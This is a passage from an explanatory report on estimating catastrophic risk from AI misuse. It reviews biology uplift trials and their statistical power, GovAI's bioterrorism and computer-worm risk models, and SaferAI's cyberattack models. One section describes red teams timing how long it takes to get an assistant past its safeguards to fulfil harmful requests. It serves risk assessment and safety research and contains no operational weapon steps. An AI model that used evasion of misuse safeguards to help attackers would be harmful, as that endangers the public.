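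Their other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

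Anthropic ran its trial to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter protections. From its threat analysis, it had concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would add significant risk. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42 percent, an uplift of 1.70 times. Opus 4's uplift was also below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger and applied the stricter protections. All participants' plans had critical failures, whether or not they used AI.

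### Why a ratio of plan scores is not a ratio of success rates

A rubric gives credit for each part of a plan that is right, whereas an attack succeeds only if every necessary part works. Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, and a score of 25 percent means that each step has a 25 percent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole plan works with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. With a score of 63 percent, the probability is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1 percent. Multiplying the score by 2.5 therefore multiplies the chance of success by about 10,000.

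Now suppose that nobody can get one particular step of the ten right, even with AI. The scores could still be 25 and 63 percent, but the chance of success would be zero in both groups. The critical failures suggest that Anthropic's trial was closer to this case, at least for the plans as written. A real attacker might discover a failure and correct it, so the true chance isn't necessarily zero. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether AI raised the chance of success ten-thousandfold or not at all.

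The scale also limits how large the measured uplift can be. With the control group at 25 percent, a perfect score would be an uplift of 4 times and a raw uplift of 0.75, so no model, however dangerous, could have reached either version of Anthropic's upper threshold in this trial. The lower threshold of 2.8 times corresponded to a score of 70 percent, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's score.

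With groups this small, seven points is well within the uncertainty. Anthropic does not define the ±13 percent in its account of the trial. If it is the standard deviation among the nine people in each group, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the standard error of each average, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.5. Both intervals include the threshold of 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. The trial served as a warning sign for that decision, and Anthropic says it relies on a separate probabilistic model for its best estimates of how measured uplift translates into real uplift. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the resulting danger only in words.

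A study can get closer to success rates by asking graders to estimate them. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, experts scored plans for accuracy and completeness, and also estimated the probability that each stage would succeed and that the whole plan would cause mass casualties. These estimates are in the right units for the output term, but they are opinions about plans that nobody carried out.

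In that study, some participants used the model from the start, while others first wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Plans written with the model's help sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, yet the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without adding much to what people can find online.

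### How large an effect the laboratory trial could have missed

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for a large effect, expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have given them 90 percent power to detect that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. The actual rates, 6.6 and 5.2 percent, were far below both sets of predictions.

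When successes are this rare, even a large difference can fail to reach statistical significance. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant under the trial's test. Twelve would have counted as "no significant difference", although 12 of 77 is more than twice the rate of 5 of 76.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated its power, or its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If AI doubled the odds of completing the sequence, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the chance was 73 percent.

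For a risk estimate, the upper end of the confidence interval is more useful than the significance test result. The observed difference in completion rate was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −9.9 to +6.9. We can therefore say with 97.5 percent confidence that AI access added at most 6.9 percentage points (the interval leaves out 2.5 percent at each end, and an upper bound leaves out only the top 2.5 percent). That limit is well above zero, at about seven extra successes per hundred novices.

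The same data give a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes Anthropic's figure of 2.53. So even if the two trials had measured the same quantity, their results would be statistically compatible.

The catastrophe increment is a difference, so a developer should use the interval for the difference. Multiplying the upper ratio by the observed baseline gives 2.62 times 6.6 percent, or 17.2 percent, an increase of 10.7 points instead of 6.9. The ratio's upper end is so high partly because the true baseline may be lower than the observed one, so it should not be combined with the observed baseline.

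Vaccaro and colleagues propose stricter statistical rules for such trials. They argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so a trial should have at least 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit set in advance.

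By these standards, the laboratory trial can rule out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. A fivefold uplift would have raised the completion rate to 33 percent, and by a rough calculation the trial had about a 99 percent chance of detecting that. Its interval also excludes a ratio of 5. If a doubling is the smallest effect that matters, the trial is inadequate, because its chance of detecting one was too low and its interval does not exclude a ratio of 2.

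Much tighter bounds would require very large trials. Suppose 5 percent of people complete the tasks with or without AI. To show with 95 percent confidence that AI adds at most one percentage point, researchers would need about 2,600 people in each group. That is more than 30 times as many as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which each participant worked in a laboratory for eight weeks.

### The same ratio at different baselines

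The harm implied by the pooled estimate of 1.42 depends on how often people succeed without AI, so the table shows results for the estimate and the upper end of its interval at three illustrative baseline rates.

| Success rate without AI | Extra successes per 100,000 attempts if the ratio is 1.42 | Extra successes per 100,000 attempts if the ratio is 2.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21,000 | Impossible |
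| 5% | 2,100 | 8,100 |
| 0.1% | 42 | 162 |

A ratio of 2.62 is impossible at a baseline of 50 percent because it would imply a success rate of 131 percent, so no single ratio can describe a model's effect on everyone. People who already have a high success rate have little room to improve in relative terms, even when their absolute gain is large.

The difference between relative and absolute uplift matters when comparing kinds of attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that states and similarly well-resourced groups may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose a capable group has a 20 percent chance of success and AI raises it by a tenth, to 22 percent. A novice who starts at 0.1 percent would have to become 21 times as likely to succeed to gain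 the same two percentage points.

The ratio for a single task can also mislead when an attack requires several tasks. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. Hong and colleagues did not find this compounding in their model, which gave an estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. But a developer with only a single-task ratio cannot assume that the ratio for a long project is as small.

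### From volunteers to attackers

About four in five of the laboratory participants were undergraduates. They worked alone, could not ask anyone for advice and were not allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions. A determined attacker would face none of these rules and might continue for longer than eight weeks. The trial therefore probably understates what a persistent person could achieve, with or without AI. It also didn't measure whether people with AI would gain more from the extra time than people without it.

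The attacker might not be a novice. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novice uplift is probably the wrong measure of existential risk because help for experts matters more and comes first. Hong and colleagues offer a reason to take this seriously, which is that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, whereas a novice may not know enough to do either. In their trial, the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group, but not the right ones any sooner. But there are many more novices than experts, so even a small uplift per person could matter if enough of them tried. The trial included no experts, so it cannot settle which group's uplift matters more.

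People more skilled at using AI models might have gained more from them. All participants received four hours of training in using them, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, participants who used AI heavily were not detectably more successful at the cell task than those who used it little, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

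Other features of the trial would make its figures too high for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and they completed the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. Suppose only one would-be attacker in 100 could obtain such a laboratory. If AI does not help with obtaining one, the upper bound of 6.9 percentage points falls to 0.069 points per would-be attacker. If AI does help, the trial did not measure all of its effect. Turning either figure into a yearly risk also requires an estimate of how many people try.

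*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user, because a lone actor, an organized group and an insider face different obstacles. An insider may already have the access and materials that a novice lacks, so a bound derived from novices is weak evidence about uplift for insiders, who could matter most for a vaccine laboratory.

### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

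Neither trial could use the real task. Anthropic tested knowledge directly relevant to weapons, but participants only wrote plans. It calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios", which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. To be cautious, it still judged the plans against a threshold similar to the one from its threat analysis. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, question whether developers' evaluations capture the physical obstacles. The laboratory trial captured some of these obstacles, but it used harmless materials and simplified procedures.

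A stand-in task must also have the right difficulty. If nearly everyone succeeds, AI has no room to help, and if nearly everyone fails, the trial has too few successes to compare. Hong and colleagues had too few successes on their hardest tasks. Anthropic had the opposite problem in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The pilot showed no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well on its basic tasks. Anthropic concluded that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts had suggested. The low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' larger trial suggest that this does not hold for harder work.

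Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether a safe task can stand in for a dangerous one. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and check whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones. Only then would they extend the result to a dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring an R² above 0.25 on new data. This is a low bar for a decision about catastrophic risk, since up to three quarters of the variation in performance could remain unexplained. The test also can't show that the result carries over from the most similar safe task to the dangerous one, because nobody can run the dangerous one to check.

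### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

The laboratory participants mostly used models that were available in June 2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, since both the models and people's skill with them will improve. Planning trials show that a null result can quickly become outdated. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, the research organization RAND compared 15 teams in a study of models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. Anthropic describes its mid-2025 results from a similarly designed study as an important update to that finding.

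Newer planning trials suggest that models have continued to improve. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the most capable setup. The ratio of 2.5 is almost the same as for Opus 4 in 2025, although the two trials may have differed in their tasks and participants. The number of critical failures may be more informative. Plans by people who used Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Opus 4.6. If a few critical mistakes are what make an attack fail, making fewer of them could considerably raise the chance of success even when the score barely changes.

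The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a trial of whether its Beam model gave novices more help than a competing model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial had 20 participants and found no statistically significant difference. Reflection still concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but gave the small sample and an outlier among its reasons for not drawing a stronger conclusion.

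The small sample is a reason to doubt that conclusion as well. Even if all ten members of a group failed a task, their true success rate could be as high as 26 percent. A comparison between two models also can't show that both are harmless, because they might be equally helpful. Showing that they are harmless would require a group without AI and enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to matter. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

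*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* notes that such trials can take months to plan and run, which makes it hard to keep up with new releases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard benchmarks. Researchers would fit a regression of uplift on benchmark scores, using models already tested in trials, and run new trials only for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift is worryingly high.

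The laboratory trial shows how such a forecast could go wrong. Hong and colleagues chose models that performed strongly on biology benchmarks, but found no significant effect on whether participants completed the core sequence. A regression fitted to results like this might predict that benchmark gains bring little practical help, which could stop being true once models give reliable advice on the steps where novices now fail. The regression would also need results from many comparable trials. Existing trials range from written plans to laboratory work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies.

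## From uplift to expected deaths and damage: GovAI's two risk models

An uplift trial might show that AI help raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, but a developer can't estimate from that result alone how many people would die. That also depends on how many people could attempt an attack, how many of them would, and how much harm a successful attack does. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization, has published two reports that estimate these numbers, one on bioterrorism and one on computer worms. Each starts from a hypothetical test result and calculates the expected harm per year.

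### From science graduates to epidemics

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered a single scenario in which one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, releases an engineered virus that kills more than 10,000 people. Lone actors are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could change their prospects the most. The estimate leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so it covers only part of the biological risk.

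The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempts per person per year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti uses education statistics to estimate that the world has about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others who could afford an attempt. Their chances of success in the laboratory are much harder to estimate. Righetti combined published estimates, interviews, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), whose answers spanned several orders of magnitude. The resulting success rates are about 20 percent for people with doctorates and 1 percent for graduates.

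Operational success means overcoming obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police. Righetti estimated its likelihood using reference classes, which are sets of similar past events. In a database of individuals who tried to acquire biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. Only 2 of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. These rates range from 6 to 78 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on which events seem comparable.

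The attempt rate is also based on historical cases. Righetti counted about two past cases of science graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have, which comes to roughly 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Assassination attempts on US presidents suggest a rate of about 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03 for graduates, midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and 0.3 for people with doctorates.

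Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20 percent. This figure draws heavily on private conversations with experts, and the report omits much of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so outsiders can't fully check the figure. The history of natural pandemics suggests about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

Righetti then supposes two study results. In a randomized trial, AI raises the share of graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months by 10 percentage points. In a separate study of operational planning, judges rate AI-assisted plans as satisfactory. The table shows the results of multiplying Righetti's central values, using an operational success rate of 26 percent for graduates and others (the report's summary gives 33 percent).

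| Group | Capable people today | Capable people with AI | Yearly chance of an attack today | Yearly chance of an attack with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| All | 124,000 | 1,132,000 | 0.8% | 5.7% |

If one attack in five becomes an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16 to 1.1 percent. Righetti's simulations gave similar figures of 0.15 and 1.05 percent.

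Only about a third of this increase comes from the effect that the trial would measure. The rest follows from Righetti's judgements that an AI which helped graduates this much would also double the success rate of people with doctorates, raise that of everyone else tenfold, and double the rate at which graduates and others make attempts. These judgements are plausible, but a developer whose trial produced exactly the assumed result would still have no direct evidence for most of the added risk.

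Even the measured part may be too high. Righetti estimates that only about a third of the people who put a month into such a project would continue for three months, but the model applies the full 10-point gain to every graduate who tries. If only those who stayed for three months gained, the average gain would be about 3 points, although people who stayed longer might gain more than 10.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper bound on the benefit of AI access was 6.9 percentage points. If that bound applied to all graduates and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise by roughly 0.2 percentage points under the same calculation.

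### Checking the headline figures

GovAI's online summary of the bioterrorism report gives different numbers from the report itself. In the summary, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year. That is $12 million per death. If the 10,000 deaths result from the half-point increase, each epidemic kills 2 million people on average. In the full report, the chance rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths. At $8.75 million per death, a value that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency uses, the damage is about $100 billion.

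Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median probabilities match those in the online summary, but their estimate of expected deaths rose by only 6,000, from 2,000 to 8,000. Because they were reviewing Righetti's analysis, their broad agreement with it is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. The Forecasting Research Institute survey that informed the model produced somewhat higher figures. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain capabilities.

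Righetti reports 14,000 expected deaths a year, but multiplying the report's 1.05 percent chance of an epidemic by its estimate of 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000. The figures differ because 14,000 is a median. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each with different values for the six factors, and reported the middle result. Unlike an expected value, a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are.

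The difference is large because the results are spread out, with 90 percent of them between 1,200 and 305,000 deaths. If they follow a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, their mean is about four times their median. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. By the same reasoning, the added chance of an epidemic would be about 2.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. A developer calculating the catastrophe increment should use the means, because the probability of an event is an average over everything the developer is unsure about.

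### Computer worms

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated the economic damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions of either could have cost around $100 billion.

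Both attacks used tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked no more than two months earlier. Halstead and Righetti infer that the main obstacle is developing a tool of this kind, which they call an elite exploit and which breaks into widely used software without the victim doing anything. They also infer from history that many people would be willing to use one. Of the 17 major worm attacks they examined from 1998 to 2023, most happened before 2005, and low-skilled individuals probably launched many of them. Better security later made such attacks too difficult for them.

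The assumed test result is that AI enables 25 percent of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 such hackers, so between 2,500 and 25,000 people would gain the ability. They divide potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and estimate for each class:

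p = capability × willingness

Here p is the chance that someone in the class launches a major worm in a given year. The chance of at least one attack from any class is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected damage. Subtracting the expected damage without the new capability gives the increase.

The model can understate the risk from a large class of actors because it defines capability as the chance that a typical member could launch a worm, and willingness as the chance that at least one member would want to. Suppose ten hackers are willing and each has an independent 25 percent chance of being able to launch one. The chance that at least one is able is 94 percent, but the formula gives 25 percent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of actors, as in the bioterrorism model, might have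 been better.

They also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters answered in each of the two waves, along with eight cybersecurity experts in the first and four in the second. The experts were chosen because they were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. The respondents' median probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled when they supposed that the assumed capability was widely available. Their median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The model gave a smaller increase in expected damage, $1 billion to $10 billion, partly because it counts only the first major attack of the year.

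Calculating how much risk the tripling adds requires a baseline, and past attacks provide a rough one. In the 26 years Halstead and Righetti examined, NotPetya is the only attack whose damage they put at $10 billion, which gives a rate of about 4 percent a year. Tripling that rate would add about 8 percentage points.

Two assumptions raise the estimates. By default, anyone can download the AI model and use it without safeguards. The formula also leaves out any benefit to defenders, which is the purpose of a project to patch software.

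The survey's forecasts of when AI would reach the assumed capability are probably too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but they answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a large improvement in developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti find it difficult to rule out that a model at Mythos's level would meet their standard if its developer released it openly without safeguards.

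### Red-team effort as a cost to attackers

To account for a model's safeguards, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how long they delay malicious users. Members of a red team pose as malicious users and try to get a protected AI assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, while the developer records how long this takes. The developer then assumes that real attackers would lose a similar amount of time.

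Experts supply the number of attempts per year, the damage per success, how long attackers would persist, and how their chance of success grows with the time they invest. The increase in risk is

attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the protected assistant − average chance without AI)

Suppose attackers give up after six months, and in that time have a 1 percent chance of success without AI and 4 percent with an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards uses up half their time, they get only three months' worth of help, which might give them a 2 percent chance. With five attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the assistant adds 1,500 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 500 with them.

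Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It holds the number of attempts fixed, whereas nearly half of the increase in Righetti's scenario comes from more people deciding to try. It also requires a red team at least as competent as the attackers, a weakness it shares with control evaluations. The delay from evading safeguards affects only people who need the assistant's help. Once a project's results are in a public archive, anyone can read them without that delay.

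### From a yearly rate to one task

These models estimate yearly harm across a whole society in which a capability is available to the people who might misuse it. One task may produce nothing of the kind, or may produce something that never leaves the building. Converting a yearly rate into the output term for one task requires three more factors:

O = g × t × k × s

- g is the added yearly chance of catastrophe if the capability were widely available.
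- t is the number of years for which the output stays useful to attackers.
- k is the chance that this task's output confers the capability.
- s is the chance that the output reaches the people who would misuse it.

In the earlier formula O = r × u, r corresponds to k × s and u to g × t. For the vaccine project, suppose g is 0.5 percentage points a year, as in GovAI's summary. If the results have a 5 percent chance of reaching attackers and a 1 percent chance of conferring the capability, and would give attackers a two-year head start, the output term is 5 in a million. The values other than g are invented, and no trial or survey described so far measures them. Together they make the output term a thousand times smaller than g.

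**How long the output stays useful.** The output adds risk until attackers could have obtained the same capability elsewhere or defenders have made it useless. A list of software flaws loses much of its value once users install the patches, whereas a fact about a pathogen stays true. If worms would add 8 percentage points of risk over a year, two months of exposure would add about 1.3 points at a constant rate. But the rate might not be constant, because attackers who expect a patch have a reason to hurry. In 2017, two major attacks followed the leak within two months.

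**Whether the output provides the capability.** Few tasks would produce the whole capability that GovAI assumes, so a partial result needs its own value of g. This value can't be a fixed fraction of the full one because the model's factors multiply. A result that doubles the laboratory success rate adds twice as much risk if something else has already doubled the number of attempts. The risk from the vaccine project therefore depends partly on which other AI tools attackers can use.

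**The added risk depends on whether the help reaches anyone who would misuse it.** Suppose a model gives one randomly chosen graduate enough help to raise their chance of laboratory success by 10 percentage points. With Righetti's central values, the added chance of an epidemic is about 1 in 6 billion a year, mainly because so few people would attempt an attack. If the developer published the same help as a tool that all 20 million graduates used, the added chance would be 20 million times as large, or about 0.3 percentage points a year.

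People who ask for such help are not a random sample. If they were 10,000 times as likely as other graduates to attempt an attack, one answer to one of them would add about 1.6 in a million a year to the risk. But the developer can close that person's account or improve the safeguards before the next request, whereas it can't recall a published tool. Keeping a tool private doesn't reduce s to zero either, because private tools can leak, as the National Security Agency's did.

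### Whether expected deaths can replace the chance of a catastrophe

GovAI's main results are mostly expected deaths or expected damage in dollars, but the catastrophe increment is the probability of an event above a chosen size. A developer needs information about how large the events would be to convert one into the other.

Even without that information, Markov's inequality gives an upper limit on the probability of at least x deaths, which is the expected number of deaths divided by x. If a capability causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, the chance that it causes at least a million in a year is at most 1 percent. For a threshold of 50 deaths, the limit is 200, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

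Two tasks with the same expected damage can also differ greatly in their chance of causing a catastrophe. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts global cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, so a 20 percent increase would add $100 billion a year, spread across many separate crimes. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers a single attack that does $100 billion of damage. Such an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is far more than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has done. An AI tool that made small frauds a little easier could add more expected damage than one that slightly raised the chance of such a blackout, yet not increase the probability of a catastrophe at all.

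Which capability matters more can depend on whether risk is measured by expected deaths or by the probability of an epidemic. In another scenario, Righetti supposes that AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 percent, but median yearly deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because each epidemic could be much larger. If the range for deaths per epidemic describes how much epidemics vary, the yearly chance of one that kills more than 10 million people is about 0.05 percent without this help, and the chance of one that kills more than 100 million is slightly higher than that with it. A developer who counted all epidemics above 10,000 deaths equally would miss most of the difference.

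Another problem with money thresholds is that they require putting a dollar value on a death. Righetti concludes that the original scenario would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which the report gives as $100 billion. With the 10,000 deaths in GovAI's summary, the total is $120 billion at $12 million per death but only $87.5 billion at $8.75 million. The comparison also uses a yearly average, although the threshold could equally apply to a single event. An epidemic that killed 2 million people would cost $17.5 trillion at the lower value per death, far above the threshold however unlikely the epidemic was.

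Forecasts for different thresholds are hard to compare for similar reasons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert sees a 62 percent chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 researchers saw a 12 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2030. Spread evenly over the years, both forecasts come to roughly 3 or 4 percent a year, although one death threshold is 20,000 times the other. The surveys had different respondents, and the shared dollar threshold may matter more than the number of deaths.

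The choice of harm threshold can change the result within a single model. Righetti counts only attacks that kill more than 10,000 people, while California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An outbreak contained after 500 deaths would therefore count under the law but not in the model. With Righetti's central values, AI adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic and about 5 points to the yearly chance of an attack. Under California's definition, the increase could be anywhere between the two, depending on how many contained attacks would still kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

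## Asking experts for numbers: SaferAI's cyber risk models

Most of the added risk in GovAI's models comes from judgements that no trial has tested, such as how many more people would attempt an attack. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to collect such judgements systematically. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks nine kinds of cyberattack into steps, gathers estimates of how AI would change each step, and combines them into a figure for yearly damage. Human experts supplied the estimates for one kind of attack, and a language model simulating experts supplied them for the other eight.

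The nine models concern people who misuse an obedient AI, so they bear on the output term. Their method of questioning experts is also useful for the misalignment term, because some of its factors may have no better source than expert judgement. One example is h, the chance that successful sabotage leads to a catastrophe.

### Breaking an attack into parts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the method into six steps:

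1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into parameters that someone could estimate.
3. Estimate each parameter for a world without AI help, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as tasks from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems).
5. Ask experts what value each parameter would take if an AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total risk.

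For cyberattacks, a scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. The categories that Murray and colleagues use as examples allow 560 combinations. SaferAI kept nine scenarios, favouring attacks that have been common in the past and that AI seemed likely to assist. The least skilled attacker is an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments, and the most skilled is a state agency that steals designs from an arms manufacturer. Every scenario uses the same formula:

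expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step of the attack, because the attack fails if any step fails. SaferAI took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. Each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded, like the factors in the misalignment term.

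In the scenario the human experts worked on, a criminal group encrypts a small company's data and demands a ransom. SaferAI estimates that without AI, ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each step of an attack has a 50 to 90 percent chance of success, but an attack needs every step to work, so only 6.4 percent of attempts succeed. Each successful attack causes about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of $102 million a year.

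Even this baseline is uncertain. Attackers don't publish how often they fail, and published averages for ransom payments in 2024 and 2025 range from about $0.55 million to $2.7 million. The baseline also implies 128 successful attacks a year, each costing far less than a billion dollars, which is a different kind of harm from a catastrophe. The scenario closest to a catastrophe is an attack on a large electricity company that cuts off about a million customers and costs billions of dollars.

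### From a benchmark score to a probability

One parameter in the ransom scenario is the chance that attackers get into the company's network, which SaferAI puts at 60 percent without AI. It chose BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws that companies paid people to find, as the indicator for this step. Murray and colleagues ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty, mostly with a language model's help. They then asked what the chance of getting in would be if a given task were the hardest an AI could reliably solve.

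To use the experts' answers, Murray and colleagues had to place a real AI system on this scale. The best system they knew of in late 2025 had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The experts were therefore describing an imaginary AI that differed considerably from the real one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

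The table shows the simulated experts' estimates for this parameter and two others. Each cell gives the most likely value and, where available, the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| Parameter | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
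| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–1.53m) |

If nothing else changed, raising the chance of getting in from 60 to 66 percent would raise the yearly damage from $102 million to about $113 million. At 77 percent it would be about $130 million. But the range for the AI of late 2025 is 18 to 93 percent, or $30 million to $158 million. The lower end is far below the 60 percent baseline, which probably reflects doubt about how often attackers get in at all more than a belief that AI would hinder them that much.

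The AI systems of late 2026 are much better at hacking than those of a year earlier, so the right-hand column may now describe them better than the middle one. SaferAI's method lets an analyst move to a higher score without questioning the experts again.

### The four questions and the two rounds

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransom scenario had ten parameters and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had to give 50 estimates with written reasons. The work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, which is why humans assessed only one scenario.

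For each estimate, the experts answered four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

This sequence comes from the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which aims to reduce overconfidence. People who begin with a best guess tend to choose limits too close to it. Without the fourth answer, an analyst would treat an expert who is 60 percent sure that a value lies between 10 and 40 percent the same as one who is 90 percent sure.

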